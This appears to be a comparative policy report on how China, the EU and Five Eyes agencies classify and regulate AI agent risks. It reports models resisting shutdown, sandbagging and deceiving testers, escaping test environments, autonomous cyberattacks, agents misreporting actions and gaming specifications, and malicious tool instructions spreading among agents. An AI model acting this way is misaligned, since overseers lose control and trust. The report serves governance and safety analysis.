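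The more alarming kinds of autonomous behaviour are not among the four agent risks. TC260 spreads them across all three classes:

| What happens | Class | Where TC260 places it |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its testers, refuses instructions or takes permissions nobody gave it | Inherent | Model safety, as behaviour that departs from expectations |
| An agent attacks a computer system without anyone asking it to | Application | Effects on cybersecurity |
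| A fault in one machine spreads through a group | Application | Embodied AI, under group coordination |
| AI escapes human control | Derivative | Alongside effects on society, culture and ethics |

TC260's entry on unexpected behaviour draws on cases that the industry has reported, but does not name the models. Some models, when ordered to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour could make safety limits ineffective, allow models to avoid human intervention, and undermine the tests. IMDA's framework has no comparable entry.

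Autonomous cyberattack is a narrower category, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks a rule to complete it, forms the intention to attack a system, and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 separates this from attacks by people using AI. The separation is sensible because an autonomous attack leaves no criminal to pursue, and the operator may not have wanted it. But a model that breaks out of its test environment and enters an outside system fits both this category and unexpected behaviour. Classifying the incident as an autonomous attack points towards better isolation and monitoring, while classifying it as unexpected behaviour points towards better training. TC260's account of autonomous attacks mentions weak limits on the model as well as weak isolation and monitoring, so a regulator should not let the category determine the remedy.

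TC260 covers cascading failures less well. It mentions them in connection with warehouses, connected vehicles, fleets of unmanned machines and production lines, but none of its four agent risks describes an error that spreads between software-only agents, such as IMDA's example of an invented stock figure. The Mondaq commentary does list cascades as an agent risk. It gives the example of someone corrupting a medical knowledge base, which leads a treatment agent to change a drug plan and a second agent to pass the change on to many patients. A company that used only TC260's four agent risks as its checklist could overlook such failures.

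### Five grades and the life of an agent

TC260 first added principles for grading the listed risks in version 2.0, in September 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In version 3.0, the grade depends on factors including where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is, and the response should match the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades, with more detailed rules for individual industries.

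These factors combine use and capability, two of the criteria governments sort by, and add scale. The resulting grade can differ from the tier in the Opinions. Suppose one company gives an email assistant to 50 employees, and another puts the same assistant on 100 million phones. Both would fall into the lighter tier of the Opinions because they do office work. Under TC260's principles, the second should receive a higher grade because one fault could affect far more people.

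Companies will probably do much of this grading themselves. According to OhmyNews, the Framework shapes national standards, which shape the rules for each industry, and companies then apply those rules to their own systems. Singapore also leaves the rating to deployers, but IMDA gives them no common scale. If Chinese industry rules supply one, two hospitals should be less likely to rate the same agent differently.

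An appendix to the Framework sets out how to manage an agent from introduction to retirement, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. The organisation gives the agent its own identity and the least access it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When the organisation retires the agent, it revokes the credentials and ends any processes still running. This step is easy to neglect, but an abandoned agent with valid credentials may keep acting or give an attacker a way in.

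A company that follows IMDA's advice would recognize most of these controls. China and Singapore therefore agree more on what a deployer should do than on how to classify the risks. They differ more over who should act, since TC260 has separate guidance for those who develop models, those who build and run applications, and those who use them, whereas IMDA wrote for deployers. China's guidance can therefore cover deception and resistance to shutdown, which a deployer can do little about. Framework 3.0 also provides for regulatory sandboxes.

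### How the wording on loss of control changed

TC260 published the first version of the Framework on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). That version already contained a loss-of-control scenario. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

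In the 2025 version, TC260 added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival. The Carnegie Endowment paper *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) took the document as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models.

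The 2026 version applies the same principle to agents and names loss of control over their behaviour as a prominent risk. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and warns that the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what people can foresee and control. The main list's entry on unexpected behaviour describes models that evade shutdown and deceive testers.

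The largest change is from speculation about future machines to behaviour that people have already reported. This makes the text more useful to a regulator, because a tester can order a model to shut down and see whether it does, while nobody knows how to test a system for self-awareness. The reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs outside tests, and TC260 attributes it only to individual models.

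The phrase "loss of control" still covers very different events. The Opinions list "loss of operational control" as a security problem alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, so it could include an assistant that ignores its owner for a few minutes. The derivative risk in Framework 3.0 is AI escaping human control altogether, which is closer to the strict meaning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone quoting a Chinese official on loss of control therefore needs to check which meaning the official intended.

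### Whether hard limits are enough

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts are unconvinced by the larger scenario, which they think assumes "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". An agent needs computing power, money and access to do great damage, and people control all three. They can set computing quotas, credit ceilings and access limits, and they can shut the system down. On this view, American warnings about agents that trade online or find grey markets to gain more resources are often overstated.

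One strength of the argument is that it doesn't depend on knowing what the model is trying to do. An agent with a spending limit of 1,000 yuan cannot spend 10,000, whether it has misread its instructions or is deceiving its owner. IMDA's preference for structural limits over prompts has the same advantage.

But in the cases Framework 3.0 describes, the limits did not hold. A shutdown mechanism is no safeguard if the model can edit the script that triggers it. An agent that gets into someone else's system may find computing power and credentials there that its own operator's quotas do not cover. The Straits Times mentions two further cases from 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

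TC260 attributes the break-outs to vulnerabilities and faulty configuration, which engineers can repair, so a defender of hard limits could answer that these limits were badly built. That is a fair answer for any single system. It is less reassuring across a whole economy, because every deployer would have to find its own weaknesses before a capable agent does. Limits are also harder to impose on models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The experts' argument therefore supports investing in hard limits, but not setting aside the larger danger.

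Senior officials have sounded more worried. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 used almost the same words in September. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) quotes Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warning on 1 September about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real production systems. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026) reports that two weeks later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control".

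Some official warnings are mainly about foreign AI capabilities. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models posed a danger to China's critical infrastructure. That concern would remain even if the models obeyed their operators perfectly.

The officials and the sceptical experts may also be closer than they appear. Both expect technical controls to work, and they disagree mostly about how serious the consequences could be if the controls fail. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, and they rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. They have not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American company Anthropic has advocated. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, said in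 the report that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

### What binds a company

The Opinions contain no start date and no penalties, and much of the text consists of plans to study, explore or encourage something. It therefore doesn't support some commentators' claim that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. China's State Council calls them guidelines in its English notice, and Mondaq's commentary calls them a policy document.

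The date probably belongs to separate measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao discusses those measures together with new ethics guidelines and the agent policy. She dates all three to July 2026, although the agencies had issued the agent policy in May. Readers could easily conclude from such groupings that a single date applied to everything.

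News reports have also made the Opinions sound stricter than they are. The Straits Times writes that they "require" developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. In the bilingual text at Sinocism, this passage is in a paragraph on building better tools and sets a goal for the industry without placing a duty on any particular company. The section on sector tiers is worded more firmly, but it is addressed to regulators, who are to impose filing, testing and recalls in accordance with laws, regulations and standards. A company's duty would have to come from one of those.

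Framework 3.0 is not mandatory either, but Wen expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores it could therefore find it harder to persuade an inspector that its precautions were adequate. The framework carries additional weight because CAC, which supervises the companies, also guided the drafting.

Existing laws apply to agents. Zhao notes that the earlier measures on generative AI deal mainly with content, algorithms and data, and give little guidance on agents. Mondaq's commentary lists some other sources of liability, including laws on cybersecurity, personal information, contracts and compensation for harm. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent only needs to look up orders, but the shop has also given it access to refunds, and it starts issuing them by mistake. The authorities or a court may find that the shop failed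 to set reasonable limits on the agent's permissions. A company may also lose a dispute because it cannot prove who authorised an action. Companies therefore have a legal reason to restrict permissions and keep logs, even though the documents that recommend these controls aren't binding.

### The planned mandatory standard

A planned national standard is likely to be the first document to place binding safety requirements on agents in general. The Standardization Administration of China announced the project on 27 June 2026 in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The standard's planned English title is "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application".

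The notice classifies the standard as mandatory and allows 18 months for the project, which would end in late December 2027. It sets no date for the standard to take effect. CAC is responsible for the standard, and TC260 will manage the work. The drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. *The Standard* reported in September that drafting had begun, and Tse said it would be the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world.

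The announcement doesn't describe the standard's contents, but Framework 3.0 is a reasonable guide to them because TC260 has a role in both projects. The framework's controls on identity, permissions and human approval would be the easiest to turn into requirements that an inspector can check. It would be much harder to define a passing result for a model that hides its abilities during tests. Because the standard is for agent applications, it might also leave the underlying model to other rules.

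Other standards are moving faster. On 26 June the same authority presented seven guidance documents on how agents connect with each other, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). They cover general architecture, identity codes, identity management, and agent description, discovery, interaction and tool use. The documents are voluntary, but the authority plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after trials with pilot organisations. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may then need an identifier that meets Chinese standards.

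An identity code would make it easier to trace an action to an agent and to whoever was responsible for it, but would not make the agent less likely to take that action. The draft safety requirements that Chinese standard setters published on 29 July come closer to prevention, since they cover how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), they would extend Chinese rules beyond content moderation and training data controls to systems that act autonomously. If the final text covers errors as well as attacks, it could also address the cascades between software agents that TC260 left out of its four agent risks.

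A general AI law could eventually go further than any of these standards. China Policy reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, and in August a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into such laws.

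## European Union: classes set by use and by model capability

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the frameworks in Singapore and China. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. It has no class for AI agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this deliberate and say that lawmakers defined AI systems by what they do so that the definition would still apply as designs changed. The definition covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings, and agents meet every part of it.

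The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that certification bodies use to show which technologies they can test. The code places no duty on companies that make or use agents.

An agent can still come under the Act through the use its provider intends, the model inside it, or both. The resulting duties may fall on different companies. Suppose a French start-up builds a recruitment agent on an OpenAI model and sells it to a supermarket chain. OpenAI has duties as the model's provider, the start-up has duties as the agent's provider, and the supermarket has lighter duties as its deployer.

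### Four classes of use

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest consists of nine banned practices. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* identifies two of these, harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, as particularly relevant to agents. For example, a shopping agent trained to increase sales might learn to pressure confused elderly customers without being designed to. Providers may therefore need to build in safeguards against this.

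The next level is the high-risk class. A system belongs to it if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. A system also belongs if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and justice, but only specific uses within each area count. The list is closed, so a new kind of use for an agent does not count until the Commission adds it.

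The next class down carries transparency duties. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark synthetic content. An assistant that writes to a dentist's receptionist would probably have to identify itself as AI. The Act sets no special duties for the remaining systems, but data protection and other laws still apply.

Nannini and colleagues map common kinds of agent to EU law. The table gives the usual class under the AI Act for five of them, and a change of use that could put each in a different class.

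| Agent's work | Usual class | Change that could alter the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Only formatting CVs and booking interviews |
| Answering customers and issuing refunds | Transparency duties | Helping to decide who gets credit |
| Processing invoices | No special duties | Judging a person's creditworthiness |
| Writing and deploying code | Transparency duties | Serving as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
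| Searching and summarising documents | Transparency duties | Researching the law for a judge |

An agent's permissions hardly affect its risk class. A coding agent that can delete a production database usually falls into a lighter class than a recruitment agent that can only rank applicants. Critical infrastructure is a partial exception, but the 2026 amendments keep it narrow. According to their recitals, a system intended solely for automation, convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function. An agent that schedules maintenance at a waterworks to save money may therefore stay outside the high-risk class, even if a bad schedule could interrupt the water supply.

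Duties differ greatly between the classes. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains, before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must assess and reduce its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that it conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register it in an EU database. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and must inform the people it makes decisions about.

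The Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system safely with a stop button or something similar. OpenClaw would have failed this requirement when it deleted Summer Yue's emails, but the requirement would not have applied because tidying a private inbox is not on the Annex III list.

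### General-purpose assistants

A recruitment agent is easy to classify, but many agents have no single purpose. The same assistant may book holidays and shortlist job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, address this issue.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it, including in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk, particularly if its abilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Prohibiting a high-risk use in the terms of service doesn't prevent this if the advertising promotes that use, for example with a demonstration video of an assistant ranking job applicants.

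DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the result as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. The presumption helps use-based classes apply to general assistants, but it depends on how a system is marketed, not on how much it can do alone. A chatbot that only gives advice and an agent that can reject applicants by email could both fall under it.

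Most providers will presumably try to exclude high-risk uses clearly. If a company ignores the exclusion and uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, responsibility moves to that company, which takes on the duties of a provider. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. A small employer could do that in an afternoon by connecting a general assistant to its recruitment inbox, perhaps without realising that it had legally become the provider of a high-risk system.

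That employer would have to document a system it did not build. The Act normally requires the original provider to supply the necessary information and technical access. But under the text in Osborne Clarke, this requirement does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion therefore keeps the provider out of the high-risk class and frees it from having to help customers who ignore the exclusion. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for providers that fail to give required assistance, but those fines would not help the employer in this example.

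The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a privacy software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. No final text appears to have come out by early December, so the treatment of general assistants could still change.

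### Human approval and teams of agents

In its guidance on Annex III, the European Commission says that human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the system is for. An agent that recommends which applicants to reject is high-risk even if a manager approves every rejection. The Act requires human oversight of such a system anyway. By contrast, IMDA treats an agent's autonomy as a factor in how likely it is to fail, and China's agent policy distinguishes decisions by who may make them.

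Human involvement can still matter through an exemption in Article 6(3). A system for a listed use escapes the class if it does one of these things without materially influencing the decision:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment.
- It prepares material for an assessment that a person then meaningfully reviews.

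Arranging interviews or removing duplicate CVs would normally qualify for the exemption, but scoring candidates would not. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never qualify. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasons, register the system and show its assessment to the authorities if they ask.

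A developer might try to use the exemption by splitting a decision among several agents. For example, a bank might use one agent to collect an applicant's documents, another to calculate what the applicant can afford, and a third to draft a recommendation for a loan officer. The first agent does only preparatory work, but the European Commission would treat all three as one system because their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft explicitly applies this principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. An agent stays outside the combined system only if it is separable and its output does not influence the decision.

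This rule is sensible and more definite than anything in Singapore's or China's guidance on groups of agents, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the three agents might come from different companies, and the passage does not specify which company is the provider of the combined system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. Second, the rule applies only if the agents together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. If two office agents began exchanging notes about staff, and managers came to rely on the notes for promotions, it would be hard to identify anyone who had intended to create a system for employment decisions.

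The draft gives firmer answers on credit than China's agent policy does. An agent that assesses a person's ability to repay an ordinary loan or a mortgage is high-risk, but one that assesses only companies is not, even when the owner personally guarantees the loan. DLA Piper explains that premium credit cards and special loans for leisure fall outside the listed use because the Commission doesn't consider them essential services. The exception for fraud detection covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, so a bank could not rely on it for a credit agent that also flags suspicious applications.

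### Behavioural drift

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the requirements for high-risk systems. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, and the drift is untraceable if the provider cannot reconstruct what changed. For instance, a recruitment agent might remember which applicants managers liked and gradually start to favour graduates of particular universities.

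Under the Act, a provider must show that a system conforms to the requirements before selling it. If an unplanned change later affects that conformity or alters the system's purpose, it counts as a substantial modification and the system needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. Nannini and colleagues identify the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for agents, because an agent may cross it without anyone deciding to change the system.

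Drift is arguably a modification even if the software is the same as on the day of sale and the agent has only stored more memories. When memory affects what the agent does, new memories can alter its choices as much as new code. The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, so a provider would have to deal with a growing bias whether or not the law treated it as a modification.

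According to the text in Osborne Clarke, a high-risk system must keep logs that help identify when it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. An agent whose drift cannot be traced fails this requirement almost by definition. Logging only the agent's actions may not be enough, because the logs could show that the recruitment agent now ranks some graduates higher without showing which memory was responsible. It is unclear how much explanation a regulator would demand.

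The paper's conclusion therefore holds for the agents it describes, but providers can avoid building such agents. They can reset the memory after each task, fix the model version, define in advance how far the agent may adapt, and regularly rerun the same test cases to detect changes. These measures make an agent less flexible, and they don't work if a model supplier updates its model without notice. Still, the paper doesn't show that every agent would be unlawful as a high-risk system.

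The European Commission is more confident about the Act. It considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both already apply. Nannini and colleagues agree that agents are covered but question whether some can comply, which the Commission does not address. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, is seeking outside help to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

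Technical standards were supposed to make the requirements more concrete. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to comply. Companies may comply by other means, but then they have to demonstrate their compliance themselves. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents.

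For now, Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also recommend enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model, much as IMDA does. The inventory would supply some of the information that the Act's classes leave out. For example, it would show that a coding agent can delete a database, which the agent's class would not.

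### Models with systemic risk

The Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, however they are used. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the large-scale harms that such models could cause.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold is easy to check but has little to do with agents, since a model trained with less computing power might still be very good at planning and using tools. The European Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as their size, number of users and performance in tests. It confirms that a model's autonomy or use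 of tools can be decisive. But autonomy has no numerical threshold, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will be designated.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties either way. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that it does not create the same presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for models.

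According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

The Code defines loss of control broadly, as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues applied the same definition to the wiped production database. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. But the Code uses this definition to assess large-scale harm, so a provider would more reasonably treat a single wiped database as a warning about the model's tendencies than as a systemic risk in itself.

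Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It could make attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out or much more damaging, for example by automatically finding weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code is the sort of misuse this definition is meant to cover.

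An agent that attacks a system on its own initiative is harder to classify. It has offensive abilities but no malicious user, and its operator may be unable to direct it, so a provider could assess it as cyber offence, loss of control or both. China's TC260 gives autonomous attacks a separate entry. The choice of category may make little difference if the provider assesses both risks together. It could matter if one team tests only whether the model helps criminals and another only whether it obeys shutdown commands, since neither would test what the agent attacks when left alone with a difficult task.

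### What a model provider must examine

Samwald and colleagues divide the sources of systemic risk into a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the circumstances of its use. For agents, the relevant capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, evading human oversight and copying itself. The tendencies include pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems. The circumstances include which tools the model can access, how closely people supervise it and how it interacts with other AI systems.

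These categories capture differences that a score for general intelligence would miss. A model might be able to copy itself to another server but show no tendency to do so, or it might try but lack the necessary access. Better training could change the tendency, and tighter permissions would remove the access. The list also includes problems that IMDA's framework leaves to model developers, such as deception and resistance to correction.

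The Code requires signatories to test a model under conditions that resemble its expected use, with equivalent tools and supporting software. A provider that sells a coding agent therefore can't rely on a test in which the model only answers questions about code. Signatories must also try to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers or deliberately performs badly. One optional safeguard is to develop ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifiers, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

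The provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines its own risk levels, mainly by the model's capabilities, and explains why it can accept a given level. Two providers could therefore use the same list and accept different levels of risk. The same problem arises with deployers in Singapore, but a European model provider has to justify its choice to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

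### Enforcement, fines and dates

The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council divided supervision of AI systems, including agents, between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises an agent when the same company or corporate group built both the agent and its model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other agents, including those that a company builds on someone else's model.

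If OpenAI sells an agent based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If the French start-up sells a recruitment agent based on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A serious failure could have causes in both, so the authorities would need to share evidence to find them.

National authorities remain responsible for systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. A supermarket that misuses OpenAI's agent would therefore answer to its national authority, even though OpenAI is supervised at EU level.

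A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office oversees can ask the office to step in. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, which is slow when an agent can do damage in minutes. The office may also act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to preserve data, and demand access to an AI system and an explanation of how it works. It can also make a company's promises legally binding.

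High-risk providers under the AI Office's supervision will have to report serious incidents to it. Singapore's framework has no such duty.

The maximum fine depends on the breach. For banned practices, it is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The text in Osborne Clarke sets a limit of €15 million or 3% for most other breaches and for model providers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits for breaches of the system rules. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate over an AI system.

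The AI Office may have more powers than it can use. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the Office adequate resources but set no number. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first information requests to model providers on 24 August. The July intrusion at Hugging Face had already raised the question of how far the rules apply to models still in testing.

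The amendments also delayed most of the high-risk rules, because the standards and many national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules, including fines; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
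| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The newest ban can be enforced through more routes than the model rules. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will both enforce it and that individuals can complain or go directly to court. The dates for the high-risk rules are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again, and Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension. Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules begin.

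Until December 2027, an employer can use an agent to rank applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The employer must still obey data protection law and the Act's bans, and the model's provider already has duties. The delay affects the part of the Act that deals most directly with an agent's effects on individuals. The rules on large-scale harm from models are already enforceable.

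Some agents will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private company's agent has no final deadline. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, which would probably count as a significant design change, so many agents should lose the exemption fairly soon. An agent whose behaviour drifts without any redesign could keep the exemption.

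## Joint guidance from national security agencies, and Canada's advice

An agent's permissions hardly affect its class under the EU AI Act, but they come first in guidance that six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published on 1 May 2026. The official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian agency wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on the day it was published.

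The agencies address government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and companies that build, sell or run agents. Their basic advice is stricter than Singapore's framework. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They don't define a low-risk task, though, and many of their recommendations concern high-impact actions. The restriction is probably meant to be temporary, because the agencies tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, extend access gradually, and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until standards and testing methods mature.

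The agencies also advise companies to fit agents into their existing security practices rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline, because agents are software that runs on networks. Sometimes a company shouldn't use an agent at all, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

### Five groups of risk

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets an agent with more permissions to act for them. The main control is least privilege, which the agencies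 apply to time as well as scope, so credentials expire when the job is done.

Design and configuration risks concern how the system checks access and keeps its parts separate. Suppose a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without reviewing what the component can reach. The system checks permissions only when it starts up. If an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old approvals, and the attacker can move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check permissions at every request and separate agents with different functions. This group overlaps with the first, since both examples begin with too much access, but the company in the first example needs to cut its agent's permissions, while this one needs to rebuild its checks.

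Behaviour risks include what researchers call specification gaming, in which an agent reaches a goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not reverse this. The main control is human approval before any action that has a high impact or is hard to undo. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

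The agencies suggest that several agents approve each other's work when an action has moderate stakes, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Human approval also works less well against deception, which the agencies place in the same group. They note that an agent may misreport its actions to avoid shutdown, or hide a security weakness it has found. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account could approve the wrong action. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the system's logs. They also want organisations to try agents in an isolated test environment first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* covers these environments.

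Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. The agencies imagine a group of agents that plan, look up information and carry out tasks for each other. A small flaw makes them replan repeatedly until they strain the system's resources. Some then produce false output, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool whose instructions spread to the other agents. The main control is to isolate parts of the system so that a failure in one can't reach the rest. Companies should also keep a list of approved tools with plainly worded descriptions, because agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

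The last group, accountability risks, makes the others harder to find and repair. Suppose several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment. Each made part of the decision and the records are scattered, so nobody can establish which component or design choice was at fault. The agencies recommend a unified log of everything that passes between agents, kept where the agents can't change it. They also put invented answers in this group, which is odd, because a false answer can do damage even when the records are good.

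### Where misuse, loss of control and cascades fall

The agencies spread misuse across the first four groups instead of giving it its own, because they sort attacks by the weakness that lets the attacker in. One of their examples of a behaviour risk is misuse by an insider. An employee asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. In nearly all these cases, the attacker turns somebody else's agent against its operator. A group that runs its own agent, as in the espionage campaign with Claude Code, will ignore advice on restricting it. The guidance can help the targets of such a campaign mainly through ordinary cyber security.

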